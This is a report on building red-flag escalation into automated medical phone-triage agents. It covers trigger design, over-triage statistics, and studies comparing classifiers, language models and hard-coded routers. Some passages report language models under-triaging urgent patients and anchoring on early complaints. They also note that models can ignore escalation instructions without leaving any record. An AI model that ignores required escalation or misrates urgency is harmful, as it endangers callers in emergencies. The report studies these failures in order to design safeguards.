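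The last three parts are an owner (a named clinician who is responsible for the entry), a source and a review date. They are useful when a guideline changes or an incident forces a revision, because someone then has to find every entry affected. For example, after Dutch GPs revised their stroke guideline in December 2024, the NTS board divided sudden loss of part of the visual field into loss that began less than 12 hours ago, loss that began earlier and loss that has already passed.

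### Three complete entries

These drafts are for an imaginary general practice, whose clinicians would have to check and approve them before use.

| | Sudden one-sided weakness | Fever during chemotherapy | Suicidal thoughts with a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Weakness, numbness or drooping of the face, arm or leg on one side | Temperature of 38 °C or more, or shivering or feeling feverish without a thermometer | Thoughts of ending one's life, with a method in mind |
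| Qualifiers | Began within seconds or minutes, or the caller can't say how it began; any age | Chemotherapy in the past six weeks; any age; counts even if the caller feels well or a painkiller has brought the fever down | Any age; counts even if the caller says there is no immediate plan |
| Wording callers use | "Dad's face has dropped"; "my arm's gone dead"; "she keeps dropping her cup" | "I'm burning up"; "I can't stop shivering"; "I've felt fluey since my last treatment" | "I know how I'd do it"; "I've got what I need in the house" |
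| Required action | Connect to the ambulance service; if the symptom has gone, warm transfer to a nurse | Warm transfer to the cancer centre's emergency line, or to the practice nurse if nobody answers | Warm transfer to a clinician, never a queue; ambulance if the caller has acted or is about to |
| Time limit | Start at once; nurse within 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Clinician within 5 minutes; ambulance at once |
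| Owner | Practice's clinical lead | Lead GP for cancer care, with the cancer centre | Lead GP for mental health |
| Source | Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, neurological protocol | Cancer centre's own guideline; time limit by analogy | Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, call-staff table; local crisis policy |
| Review date | October 2027 | October 2027 | October 2027 |

Each entry requires a judgement that its sources don't fully settle. For weakness, the call-staff table allows five minutes to reach a nurse, whose protocol then requires an ambulance if the onset was sudden. Once an automated system has established that the onset was sudden, going through the nurse only adds delay, so the draft sends the call straight to the ambulance service.

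Chemotherapy can leave patients with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, which can become life-threatening within hours. The call-staff table does not mention chemotherapy, so someone reading it literally could treat a feverish 45-year-old having chemotherapy as low risk. For these patients, the draft uses the five minutes that the table gives for newborns. Cancer services commonly use 38 °C and six weeks, but the owner should replace both with the local centre's own figures.

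The table rates a suicide attempt as life-threatening and suicidal thoughts as high-risk, but has no level in between for a caller who has a method in mind. The draft keeps the five-minute limit and removes the option of queueing the call. A remark such as "they'd be better off without me" mentions no method, so it belongs under a companion trigger that makes the agent ask directly about suicide and still passes the call to a clinician.

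### A short list for everyone or a long one for a specialty

Cleveland Clinic's *Answering the Call* describes how human operators at its family health center in Willoughby Hills, Ohio, compare callers' symptoms with a very simple list of key words. They immediately send callers with chest pain, shortness of breath, loss of vision, severe abdominal pain or other emergency symptoms to a hotline. Other callers who don't need a nurse straight away get an appointment for a nurse to ring back, and the clinic aims to return all symptom calls within two to four hours.

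An operator can learn such a list quickly and doesn't have to judge how ill anyone is. But a patient whose symptom isn't on the list may wait hours. The clinic reports that incoming calls fell from 1,054 in the month before the change to 663 two months after it, but these figures don't measure how many emergencies ended up in the callback schedule. The operator also fills gaps in the list without anyone noticing, since a person who hears "tight" will probably think of chest pain even if the list has only the word "pain".

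A specialty practice's red-flag list can include symptoms that a general practice would treat as minor. Caffrey (2026), in *AI in Oncology Practice*, describes Kathy, a voice agent from the company Canopy that takes overflow calls for Highlands Oncology. In a live demonstration, a caller mentioned vomiting and Kathy immediately transferred the call to a nurse. In a family practice, the same trigger would send every caller with a stomach bug to the nurse, and few of those calls would be emergencies. The demonstration showed that the trigger can work but did not measure how often it fails.

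An automated triage system should probably check the universal list on every call and add a specialty list where it applies. Nurses using the Schmitt-Thompson protocols do something similar. When a pregnant woman has hurt her back in a fall, they look for a pregnancy protocol first, then use the one for back injuries if needed, and act on the more urgent result. A specialty list works only if the system knows which patients it applies to. Someone who rings the GP with a fever may not think to mention chemotherapy, so the universal entry for fever needs to include a question about current treatment, or the system needs access to the patient's record.

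### Combinations and worsening over time

Some emergencies consist of findings that look harmless one at a time. In 2025 the Dutch board added a chest pain rule that assigns U1, the second-highest urgency, to patients who are both pale and sweating. Deathly pallor with sweating can mean that the circulation is failing. The standard already included "ashen" as an answer option for this, but triagists sometimes chose "pale" and the urgency came out too low. Under the new rule, these patients get U1 even if the triagist chooses "pale". An automated system needs that protection at least as much, because it depends on how callers describe a colour that it can't see.

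Combinations can also narrow a trigger. Under "vomiting", a head injury in the past 24 hours used to produce U2 by itself. The board now also requires persistent vomiting, and the two together warrant an ambulance.

SmED handles combinations by weighting the answers in a network that allows an almost unlimited number of patterns. This may catch combinations that nobody thought to write down but, as Graf von Stillfried and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can draw the rules as a simple chart. For a binding rule, an explicit pair such as "pale and sweating" is safer, because a clinician can read, approve and test it.

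A worsening condition is harder to catch because the patient may still sound fairly well on the phone. NHS Pathways assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call. Suppose a woman with asthma calls for a repeat prescription. She speaks in full sentences and says her inhaler helped this morning but "isn't really touching it now". An asthma attack is a red flag in the Schmitt-Thompson call-staff table, but she hasn't said she is having one. A refill request has the lowest priority in the same table, with a one-hour limit.

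To catch her, the trigger has to compare two moments. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content supplies suitable questions, including whether the symptom is getting better or worse and what any home treatment did. Its scale for breathlessness in children also gives points to compare. A mildly affected child is breathless only when walking and speaks in sentences. A moderately affected one is breathless at rest and speaks in phrases, and a severely affected one manages single words. A trigger for anyone with asthma could read as follows, with a clinician setting the hours and confirming that the scale suits adults. It fires if any of these is true:

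- The reliever inhaler has brought no relief, or the relief has lasted less than four hours.
- Breathing has become worse by at least one step since earlier in the day, for instance from sentences to phrases.
- The caller says that breathing is getting worse but can't say how quickly.

The system then makes a warm transfer to a nurse within five minutes. If the caller can manage only single words or is struggling for breath, it connects the ambulance service at once, whatever the caller's earlier condition. The system should not use wheezing to judge improvement. In a severe attack, wheezing can fade because so little air is moving, so a caller who says "the whistling has stopped" may be getting worse.

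A parent can often tell whether a child is ill in a different way from usual. In January 2026, Stichting NTS's *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.20* introduced this as a criterion, which produces U3 when combined with the impression that the child looks ill.

Other changes show up only between one call and the next. According to Schmitt-Thompson, the course of a symptom is especially important when someone has recently examined the patient for the same problem, such as pneumonia or an infected wound. An agent that treats every call as the first cannot tell whether the symptom has changed unless it asks, so the trigger must specify whether the earlier state comes from the caller's memory or the record of the previous contact.

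## Deciding how readily a trigger should fire

A clinician who writes a trigger for chest pain must also decide how readily it should fire. It could fire whenever a caller mentions tightness, or only when the caller is also sweating. The first version catches more heart attacks but also sends a nurse many more callers who aren't having one.

### Chest pain

Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, tried three ways of sorting callers with chest pain at an out-of-hours service in Alkmaar, the Netherlands. One was the INTERCHEST score, which adds points for factors such as known heart disease, pain on effort and a feeling of pressure, and subtracts one if pressing on the chest brings on the pain. The team followed 280 callers for six weeks, during which 36 had a major event (death or a need for urgent hospital treatment). The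 counts below come from the published percentages.

| Score that counts as urgent | Callers flagged | Major events found | Major events missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 266 | 34 | 2 | 232 |
| 1 or more | 210 | 31 | 5 | 179 |
| 2 or more | 130 | 24 | 12 | 106 |

Raising the threshold from one point to two avoids 73 false alarms but misses seven more people who are seriously ill. No threshold for this score works well, because the questions barely separate the two groups. Given one caller who had a major event and one who didn't, the score ranks the first higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Marburg Heart Score reached 67% and the Dutch triage protocol 62%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a service needs better questions to reduce both.

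The Dutch protocol found 35 of the 36 major events, but it flagged 231 of the 280 callers, and only 15% of those flagged had a major event. Its sensitivity of 97% is far above the 73% that the software alone achieved in the earlier Dutch chest-discomfort study, but it is probably an overestimate. Triage assistants completed the extra study questions for only 22% of eligible callers, and these callers were more likely than the rest to have a high urgency already (81% against 62%). Dangerous cases that sounded trivial were therefore less likely to be included in the study.

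The October 2024 version of the Dutch protocol set a much higher threshold. When Manten and colleagues applied it to the same 280 callers, specificity rose from 20% to 67%, but the protocol missed 22 of the 36 major events. That figure probably overstates the misses, because the team had not collected all the answers the new version needs and counted missing symptoms as absent. The Dutch board has since changed the chest pain questions again. Still, services began using the new decision tree before anyone had validated it on other patients.

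Requiring one more symptom before a trigger fires doesn't solve the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) pooled 24 studies with 72,992 patients. Sweating was present in 47% of patients with a heart attack and 14% of those without one, so a trigger that required sweating would miss about half of heart attacks. For acute coronary syndrome as a whole, the figures were 36% and 25%, so sweating is a weak sign of it. Most of these studies took place in emergency departments, and only four used phone calls.

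*Telephone triage of patients with chest discomfort* (2020), a thesis, reports that the strongest predictors among Dutch callers were age, pressing pain, sweating and pain that spreads. The man who rang about Thursday's appointment is 61 and his chest feels tight, so he arguably has two of these four predictors before being asked any questions.

### Stroke symptoms and back pain

In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) studied 1,269 recorded Dutch calls about symptoms such as a drooping face or a weak arm. Half of the patients had had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, and 5% had another life-threatening condition. The software alone gave an adequate urgency to 72% of the patients with these conditions. Nurses overruled it in 43% of calls, which raised sensitivity from 72% to 86% and lowered specificity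 from 48% to 40%.

After the nurses' changes, 63% of flags were correct, but only because more than half of the callers were seriously ill. On a general phone line where one caller in 20 with such symptoms had a dangerous cause, about 7% of flags would be correct.

Red flags for back pain do much worse. For *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009), clinicians in Sydney asked 1,172 patients 25 red-flag questions, and researchers followed the patients for a year. Four in five patients had at least one red flag, but only 11 (0.9%) had a serious disease, including eight with a fracture. If any single flag had triggered escalation, about 940 patients would have been escalated, of whom at most 11 needed it. Using their own judgement, the clinicians raised only six false alarms but identified just five of the 11 cases.

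Only three of the fracture flags were informative: long-term steroid use, age over 70 and significant trauma. The study had just three serious cases that weren't fractures, so it provides very little evidence about flags for cancer or infection. Cochrane's *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* found 14 studies, which differed too much to pool, and most of the flags were not useful. The flags' definitions also varied, and for steroids it was often unclear how much a patient had to have taken, or for how long.

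Expert opinion has often filled such gaps. According to *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, the original Dutch chest pain protocol was based on expert consensus, and nobody validated it before services introduced it. The questions about breathlessness were also mainly expert-based, and evidence of their accuracy was lacking when Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024) set out to test them in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*. A service that takes a sensitivity figure from an emergency department or a consulting room should treat it as a first guess, because callers are a different group and nobody can examine them.

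### A thousand calls at two settings

Suppose a service takes 1,000 calls during a ten-hour night and 20 of them are emergencies. Each flagged call takes a nurse ten minutes.

| | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Emergencies found | 19 | 19.8 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 98 | 294 |
| Calls flagged | 117 | 314 |
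| Share of flags that are true | 16% | 6% |
| Nurses continuously occupied | 1.95 | 5.2 |

The false alarms come from the 980 callers who have no emergency. Over five such nights, the stricter setting would miss five emergencies and the looser one would miss one. The staffing figure is the number of flagged calls multiplied by ten minutes, then divided by the 600 minutes in the night. It assumes that nurses work without pause and calls arrive evenly, so a real rota would need more nurses.

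Loosening the setting finds 0.8 more emergencies a night and adds 196 false alarms. That is 245 false alarms, or about 41 hours of nurses' time, for each extra emergency found.

### How long lists add up

A service can drift towards the looser setting without anyone choosing it, by adding good questions one at a time. Suppose a list has thirty questions, each with a specificity of 99%, and any "yes" triggers an escalation. If the questions are independent, the probability that a caller with no emergency gets through all thirty without a flag is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. The list therefore flags about 26% of callers who have no emergency, or 255 people in the 1,000-call night. For the whole list to have a specificity of 90%, each question would need a specificity of about 99.65%.

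Answers to red-flag questions are rarely independent. Sweating, pallor and nausea often occur together, and an anxious caller may say yes to many questions. When the same callers trigger several questions, the list flags fewer people overall than it would if the answers were independent. If each of thirty questions fires on 1% of callers, the list flags 1% of callers when the same people trigger all thirty, and 30% when no one triggers more than one.

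A question that fires on the same callers as an older one adds few false alarms, but it also finds few new emergencies. Its value depends on how many emergencies it finds that the rest of the list would have missed, and how many extra false alarms it brings. A service can measure these only by running the whole list on the same calls.

Lists of red flags easily grow long. A review summarised in *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* counted 46 different red flags in 16 guidelines on back pain. In the Sydney study, 25 questions were enough to flag 80% of patients. If those questions had been independent, an average specificity of about 94% would have produced that result, even though 94% seems respectable for a single question. Nurses partly avoid this build-up of false alarms because they ask mainly about the caller's complaint, but an agent that listens for every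 trigger in every call doesn't avoid it at all.

Requiring two findings together makes a trigger more specific but less sensitive. In one study of back pain included in *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies*, a history of cancer and unexplained weight loss each had a specificity of 95.6%. Requiring both raised specificity to 99.8% but lowered sensitivity to 2.5%, so the pair would miss nearly all cancers. These figures are almost exactly what we would expect if the two flags were independent. The pair can justify a faster response for the few patients who have both findings, but it can't replace the single flags.

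### Whether heavy over-triage is acceptable

People who accept heavy over-triage argue that a missed heart attack does far more harm than a wasted call. Manten and colleagues reject both heart scores for this reason, although the scores would have spared some callers a false alarm. According to *Chest pain triage* (Willemsen and van ’t Hof, 2021), GPs already refer a moderately high share of patients to avoid missing too many serious cardiac events. In the 1,000-call example, the looser setting is worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than 245 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That trade-off seems reasonable when the emergency is a heart attack and the false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time.

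The acceptable number of misses is harder to set. Manten and colleagues cite a benchmark of no more than 1% missed diagnoses, which they translate into a rule that at most 1% of unflagged callers may have the condition. When emergencies are rare, this rule can allow a large share of them to be missed. In the 1,000-call example, a system with 90% specificity could miss eight of the 20 emergencies and still comply. A service should instead limit the share of emergencies that are missed.

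The argument against a trigger that fires readily is that unnecessary journeys tie up ambulances that people in mortal danger need, as Sakurai, Oda and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revision of the Protocol of the Telephone Triage System in Tokyo, Japan*. Tokyo's nurse-run advice line had more than 500 "red" codes, each of which called for an ambulance, and 36% of the 196,119 calls in the study were coded red. Nurses passed 29,039 of these red calls to the ambulance dispatcher. On arrival at hospital, 64% of those patients had a mild condition, 30% had a moderate one, and only 485 (1.7%) were severely ill, close to death or dead.

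Over-triage also affects hospitals. In *Clinical decision rules in the pre-hospital triage of patients with chest pain*, Aarts and Damman (2023) report that between 80% and 90% of patients who come to emergency departments with chest pain have no acute coronary syndrome, and they associate overcrowding with worse outcomes. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* cites research that links crowding and longer waits to higher mortality. Over-triage can also harm callers. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* lists needless ambulance journeys and hospital admissions among the harms that protocols should prevent.

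It is less certain that phone triage causes much of this crowding. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* describes the evidence on emergency department use as conflicting. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* reports a similar split in England, where some studies suggest that NHS 111 adds to demand and others suggest that it prevents visits. Some over-triaged callers would have gone to hospital anyway. An ambulance attending a mild case is unavailable to anyone else, but none of these sources measures how many people are harmed as a result.

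Staff may also stop believing the alerts. Erkelens and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which the vast majority of Dutch GPs thought triage with the national software led to unnecessary consultations and home visits. At the looser setting, a nurse would take about 16 flagged calls for each real emergency, compared with about six at the stricter one. A small loss of trust could cancel the looser setting's benefit. For example, if nurses recognised 98% of the emergencies passed to them at the stricter setting but fewer than 94% at the looser one, the looser setting would find fewer emergencies overall. These percentages are invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller.

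Heavy over-triage is easiest to defend when a flag only brings in a nurse and there are enough nurses to answer, and much harder when every flag sends an ambulance.

### How a nurse changes the best threshold

If the nurses who take the flagged calls recognise 95% of the emergencies and correctly stand down 80% of the false alarms, the looser setting sends 18.8 emergencies and 59 false alarms on to urgent care. The stricter setting without nurses would send on 19 emergencies and 98 false alarms. The looser setting with nurses finds almost as many emergencies and sends ambulances and hospitals about 40% fewer false alarms, but it needs 5.2 nurses.

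A nurse who hears only flagged calls can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because the missed caller never reaches the nurse. The first stage should therefore lean more towards sensitivity than it would if it worked alone. Dutch nurses hear every call, so they can catch some of what the software misses.

A second stage also loses some real emergencies. If the system finds 95% and the nurse recognises 95% of those, together they find about 90%. The loss is smaller if the system and the nurse tend to miss the same calls. The English study of double triage suggests that it can still be serious, since clinicians there underestimated the sickest patients more often than the call handlers had. To guard against this, Tokyo requires a doctor to agree before a nurse lowers the urgency, but nurses there still lowered 28% of red calls. Sakurai and colleagues had hospital results only for people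 who travelled by ambulance, so they couldn't check how many of those decisions were wrong.

The number of nurses limits how loose the first stage can be. Two nurses could just about handle the 117 flagged calls. With 314, most callers would wait, and the real emergencies would be mixed in with the other calls. The best threshold is therefore the loosest one whose flags the nurses on duty can answer promptly. If that threshold still misses too many emergencies, the service needs more nurses or should leave those calls to people.

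One complaint can also have two thresholds. Chest tightness alone could bring in a nurse, while tightness with pallor and sweating could connect the caller directly to the ambulance service. The second trigger needs stronger evidence because nobody checks it before the ambulance leaves. The 61-year-old has already said enough to reach the nurse, who can ask whether he is sweating and send an ambulance if he is.

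## Recognising a red flag during the conversation

A man who mentions a tight chest during a call about Thursday's appointment reaches a nurse only if the software detects the remark. Escalating the call from that remark to a nurse takes several steps, and the system can fail at any of them.

### From speech to action

A voice agent first has to work out when the caller has finished speaking. Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, a detector checks the text against the trigger list, and a match starts the required action. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this process in CareConnect, a booking agent from the American University of Beirut. CareConnect treats 1.5 seconds of silence as the end of a turn, transcribes the speech and checks the text for emergencies before passing it to a language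 model.

The check comes before the reply, so if it finds a match, the next thing the caller hears is about the emergency. A detector that runs alongside the agent can finish after the agent has replied. CareConnect's median response took 2.2 seconds, one in 100 took more than 8.7 seconds, and speech processing added as much as 1.2 seconds. If a detector were that slow, the agent could offer the man an appointment for Friday at ten, and he could accept and hang up before the alarm came.

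Every later step depends on the transcript. A speech recognition error can remove the word "chest" before any detector processes it, and text alone doesn't show that a caller is gasping.

### Four detectors and three phrases

The simplest detector looks for fixed phrases, such as "chest pain". A classifier can be trained on messages that someone has already sorted by urgency, then used to score new ones. A language model can also judge urgency directly if its instructions describe the levels. A separate monitor, like the one from Infinitus, checks every turn of the call but takes no part in the booking. It has to use one of the other three methods, so it makes the checking independent and continuous but doesn't interpret the caller's words any better.

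The table gives the likely result for three phrases, judging by how each detector works. These are not test results.

| | "No chest pain" | "My father had a stroke last year" | "An elephant on my chest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | False alarm, unless a rule covers "no" | False alarm, unless a rule covers relatives and past events | Missed, unless the phrase is on the list |
| Trained classifier | Depends on how many denials it learned from | Depends on how many past illnesses it learned from | Probably missed if no example resembled it |
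| Language model | Should read it as a denial | Should read it as history | Should read it as chest pressure, but may still set the urgency too low |
| Separate monitor | Same as the method inside it | Same as the method inside it | Same as the method inside it, at any point in the call |

Obvious fixes to a phrase list can make it miss other red flags. Suppose a rule ignores "chest pain" after the word "no". The agent asks, "Is this about your prescription?" and the caller answers, "No, chest pain." If the transcript omits the comma, the rule misses an emergency. A caller who says "no chest pain, just a tightness" is also still reporting a symptom, so the system should not treat the answer as a denial of the whole problem.

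References to past events cause similar trouble. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) finds likely emergencies in a large set of patient messages with a keyword score that subtracts points for past-tense wording. That is reasonable for collecting research examples, but a live caller may say, "Dad had a stroke last year and now his face has dropped again." A past-tense rule should discount only the words that describe the past event, and the detector should still check the rest of the sentence.

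A list of red-flag phrases can include "elephant on my chest", a well-known description of a heart attack, but it may miss a caller who says it feels as if someone has parked a van on him.

A monitor needs the agent's questions as well as the caller's words, because a "yes" is a red flag only when it answers a question such as "Does the pain spread to your arm?"

### Classifiers and language models on the same messages

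Zhou and Li compared trained classifiers with language models on 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. Each system had to choose between self-care, a routine visit, clinician review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care for each message. Only 26 of the messages were emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The results for each language model are from the version whose instructions contained the number of worked examples that gave it the best overall score.

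| Detector | Emergencies rated as emergencies | Emergencies rated as self-care or a routine visit |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, a classifier built on biomedical text | 7 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 17 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15 of 26 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 of 26 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 26 | 0 |

The word-count classifier found as many emergencies as the best language model. However, the language models put every emergency they missed into the group for review within 24 to 48 hours, while the classifiers directed seven or eight of the 26 patients to stay at home or book a visit.

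A day's wait is still far too long for a heart attack. If a service sent patients in both upper categories to a nurse, all 26 would have reached one, but there would also be more false alarms. This is weak evidence of safety, because zero misses in 26 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

The comparison also puts the classifiers at a disadvantage. BioBERT learned from 700 messages, and the word-count classifier from only 364 of them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied all the training labels. It also labelled the 300 test messages, and the two researchers changed 38% of those labels when they checked them. Clinicians didn't label either set, and a classifier that learned from their decisions on real calls might do much better.

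### Six language models on unfolding conversations

A caller's story comes out in pieces rather than all at once, as in a written message. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' urgency ratings improve as a conversation goes on. They used 425 nurse-patient conversations that software generated from real emergency-department records, and 50 written by two experienced clinicians. Each conversation had a correct level on the Emergency Severity Index, a US scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

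The models rated each conversation at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint. The others came after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the correct level using weighted kappa. This is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Each error is weighted by the square of its size, so rating a level 1 patient as level 3 counts four times as much as rating them as level 2. Kappa penalises over-triage and under-triage equally, so it doesn't measure safety directly.

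| Model | Complete written record | Simulated conversation, first four turns | Simulated conversation, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

All six models scored lower on the conversations than on the underlying records, and their scores didn't improve as the conversations went on. The decline from the first checkpoint to the last was clearly more than chance only for the two Qwen models. On the clinician-written conversations, kappa was higher but changed just as little, ranging from 0.42 to 0.64 after four turns and from 0.48 to 0.63 at the end. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered all six models' final scores on the simulated set.

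The models mostly assigned levels 2 and 3, and all of them under-triaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint. For a phone service, placing these patients at level 2 matters less than placing them at level 3, because level 2 still means a high-risk case.

To find out which turns the models relied on, the team removed or moved parts of the simulated conversations. Deleting later parts changed almost nothing, but deleting the opening complaint lowered kappa by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint. When the team moved the complaint to the end, scores returned roughly to normal once the models reached it.

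Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the opening complaint, that is, they settle on an early impression and fail to revise it. Their figures only partly support this. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma, deleting the complaint had almost no effect by the last checkpoint, perhaps because later turns repeat much of it. Shuffling the turns also made almost no difference by then. The complaint's content therefore seems to matter more than its position.

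That is mildly reassuring about the man who brings up Thursday's appointment before he mentions his chest. However, none of these experiments started with an administrative request, so they don't show how a model would handle his call.

Models and clinicians differed most when they could choose when to decide. In 50 of the simulated conversations, six models and three clinicians could either assign a triage level at each checkpoint or wait for more information. The models tended to decide in the first half of the conversation and the clinicians later. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached a kappa of 0.295, while the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. All three clinicians co-wrote the paper and had between three months and two years of emergency-department experience.

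The models did find relevant information in the later turns. The team had Claude and GPT-5.5 list the red flags there and counted those that both listed. In the simulated set, they averaged 3.8 per case at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5, the least urgent. In the clinician-written set, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8. Nobody checked the lists against a clinician's, and the categories were broad enough to include intermittent dizziness and insulin-dependent diabetes. Still, a system that escalated on any such flag would send many of the least urgent callers to a nurse.

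Finding the flags didn't lead to better ratings. For the four models whose internal probabilities the team could read, the probability they gave the correct level fell as the simulated conversations went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

After every exchange, the model could check only whether the caller has just reported anything on the trigger list, instead of judging how urgent the whole call is. The list would then determine the action. This design uses the model to extract information, which it does better than judging urgency, and relies on clinicians to have weighed the evidence in advance. Srirag and colleagues did not test such a design, and it would work only with triggers much more narrowly defined than their red-flag categories.

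The study has other limits as a guide to phone triage. The conversations took place in an emergency department, with vital signs that callers can rarely give. A nurse asked the questions, so the results don't show whether a voice agent would ask the right ones. Most of the text was synthetic, and newer models have since replaced the two commercial models tested. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on research that includes a test of ChatGPT Health, Ranji expects models to improve but considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks clinicians still do better at it.

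### Making the model follow a flowchart

Having the model follow a chart approved by clinicians also narrows its job. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-based system of this kind, built at the University of California San Diego and partner institutions. It uses 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family medical guide, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice.

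The system has three components, called agents. The retrieval agent uses the patient's age, sex and opening statement to find the ten charts with the most similar descriptions, then has a language model pick one. The decision agent checks whether each reply is on topic and answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure. The system moves on only after a definite yes or no. The chat agent then puts the next question into friendly language.

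The retrieval agent picked the right chart for 84.7% of simulated opening statements. The decision agent handled 99.1% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably, although these were single replies, not whole conversations. Asking the patient to clarify counted as acceptable, so the other 0.9% were replies it misread or wrongly accepted as answers. The error rate was 1.9% for short replies and 0.35% for detailed ones, which is a concern because callers often answer in a word or two.

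The 99.1% can make the whole system look more reliable than it is. If a chart takes five questions and errors are independent, about 15 out of 100 conversations would start on the wrong chart. Only about four of the other 85 would include a bad reading, so most failures would happen before the first question.

Following a chart accurately doesn't protect the patient if the system chose the wrong chart. If it chooses a chart for coughs based on the man's opening statement, it may interpret all his answers correctly and never ask whether the tightness spreads to his arm. Nothing in the later conversation looks like an error, because every step follows the chart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect or recover from a wrong chart.

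Liu and colleagues found that the retrieval agent often confused charts for symptoms that patients mention together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. A wrong choice is not always dangerous, since both of those charts may lead to emergency care. The right chart was among the three most similar 95.3% of the time, so they suggest showing patients all three. That might work on a screen, but on the phone a worried caller would have to choose between medical topics and may not know which one fits.

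A better remedy is to ask the ambulance questions before choosing a chart, as NHS Pathways does, and to keep checking for every trigger on the full list while the system follows the chart. The system would then interrupt the cough questions if the caller mentioned chest tightness.

### Rules that act independently of the model

The simplest way to make a language model escalate is to include the requirement in its instructions. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such instructions are fragile. They depend on how the model interprets them, other instructions can override them, and the system keeps no record when the model ignores one.

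Healink answers follow-up questions from patients in China and puts a router in front of its language model. The router sends messages about chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis or suicidal thoughts straight to a human clinician. Its triggers are hard-coded, so they don't depend on the model's confidence or its interpretation of the message.

CareConnect is closer to the man's case because it only handles bookings and information. Its detector looks for set patterns in English and Arabic. If the detector finds an emergency, CareConnect sends a fixed emergency message and does not pass the caller's words to the language model, GPT-4o.

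Rules like these have advantages for a binding safeguard. A clinician can read them before approving them, and the same words always produce the same result. A phrase rule still fires if the caller adds "it's nothing, honestly". It also works as well on the twentieth turn as on the first. Srirag's results give little reason to expect the same of a language model's overall rating.

Evidence that the two designs catch emergencies is thin. Guan and colleagues had physicians and another language model grade Healink's answers to patients, but they report no test of the router. CareConnect passed 144 of 150 synthetic safety cases (96%), which included emergencies and requests for medical advice and diagnosis. Hasan and colleagues say the system correctly escalated the emergencies, but they give no separate score for them, and their analysis of failures doesn't explain what went wrong in the six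 failed cases.

Both papers also refer to deterministic guarantees, but a deterministic rule guarantees only that the system will act if the words match, not that a caller in danger will use those words. Hasan and colleagues describe their patterns as high-precision and claim that this keeps missed cases to a minimum, but high precision means few false alarms, and a list of patterns can achieve that while missing most emergencies.

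The main objection to fixed rules is that they miss unexpected wording, such as chest pain described as an elephant or a parked van, and perhaps "tight since breakfast". Adding phrases to the rules helps, but callers will always use new ones. A language model is much more likely to recognise unfamiliar wording, which is a good reason to let it escalate calls too.

When CareConnect's rules miss a red flag, the caller's message goes on to GPT-4o, whose eight tools cover appointments, doctors, confirmations and general information. None of them transfers the caller to a person, so even if GPT-4o recognised the red flag, it could only tell the caller to get help.

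After Healink's router, a memory component ends any query that seems to concern someone other than the registered patient, such as a question about a grandparent sent from a child's account. This is meant to protect privacy and avoid misplaced advice, but it could also close the conversation after a message like "Dad's face has dropped" if the message matched none of the router's triggers. People often phone on behalf of relatives, so a phone service should never let a privacy check end a call before both detectors have checked for an emergency.

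### Why either can escalate and neither can cancel

Fixed rules and language models tend to fail on different callers, so a system that uses both can catch more emergencies than either alone. How many more depends on what the system does when they disagree. In this invented example, the rules catch 80% of emergencies, the model catches 85%, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 1,000 other calls |
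|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 80 | 50 |
| Language model alone | 85 | 100 |
| Either can escalate | 97 | 145 |
| Both must agree | 68 | 5 |

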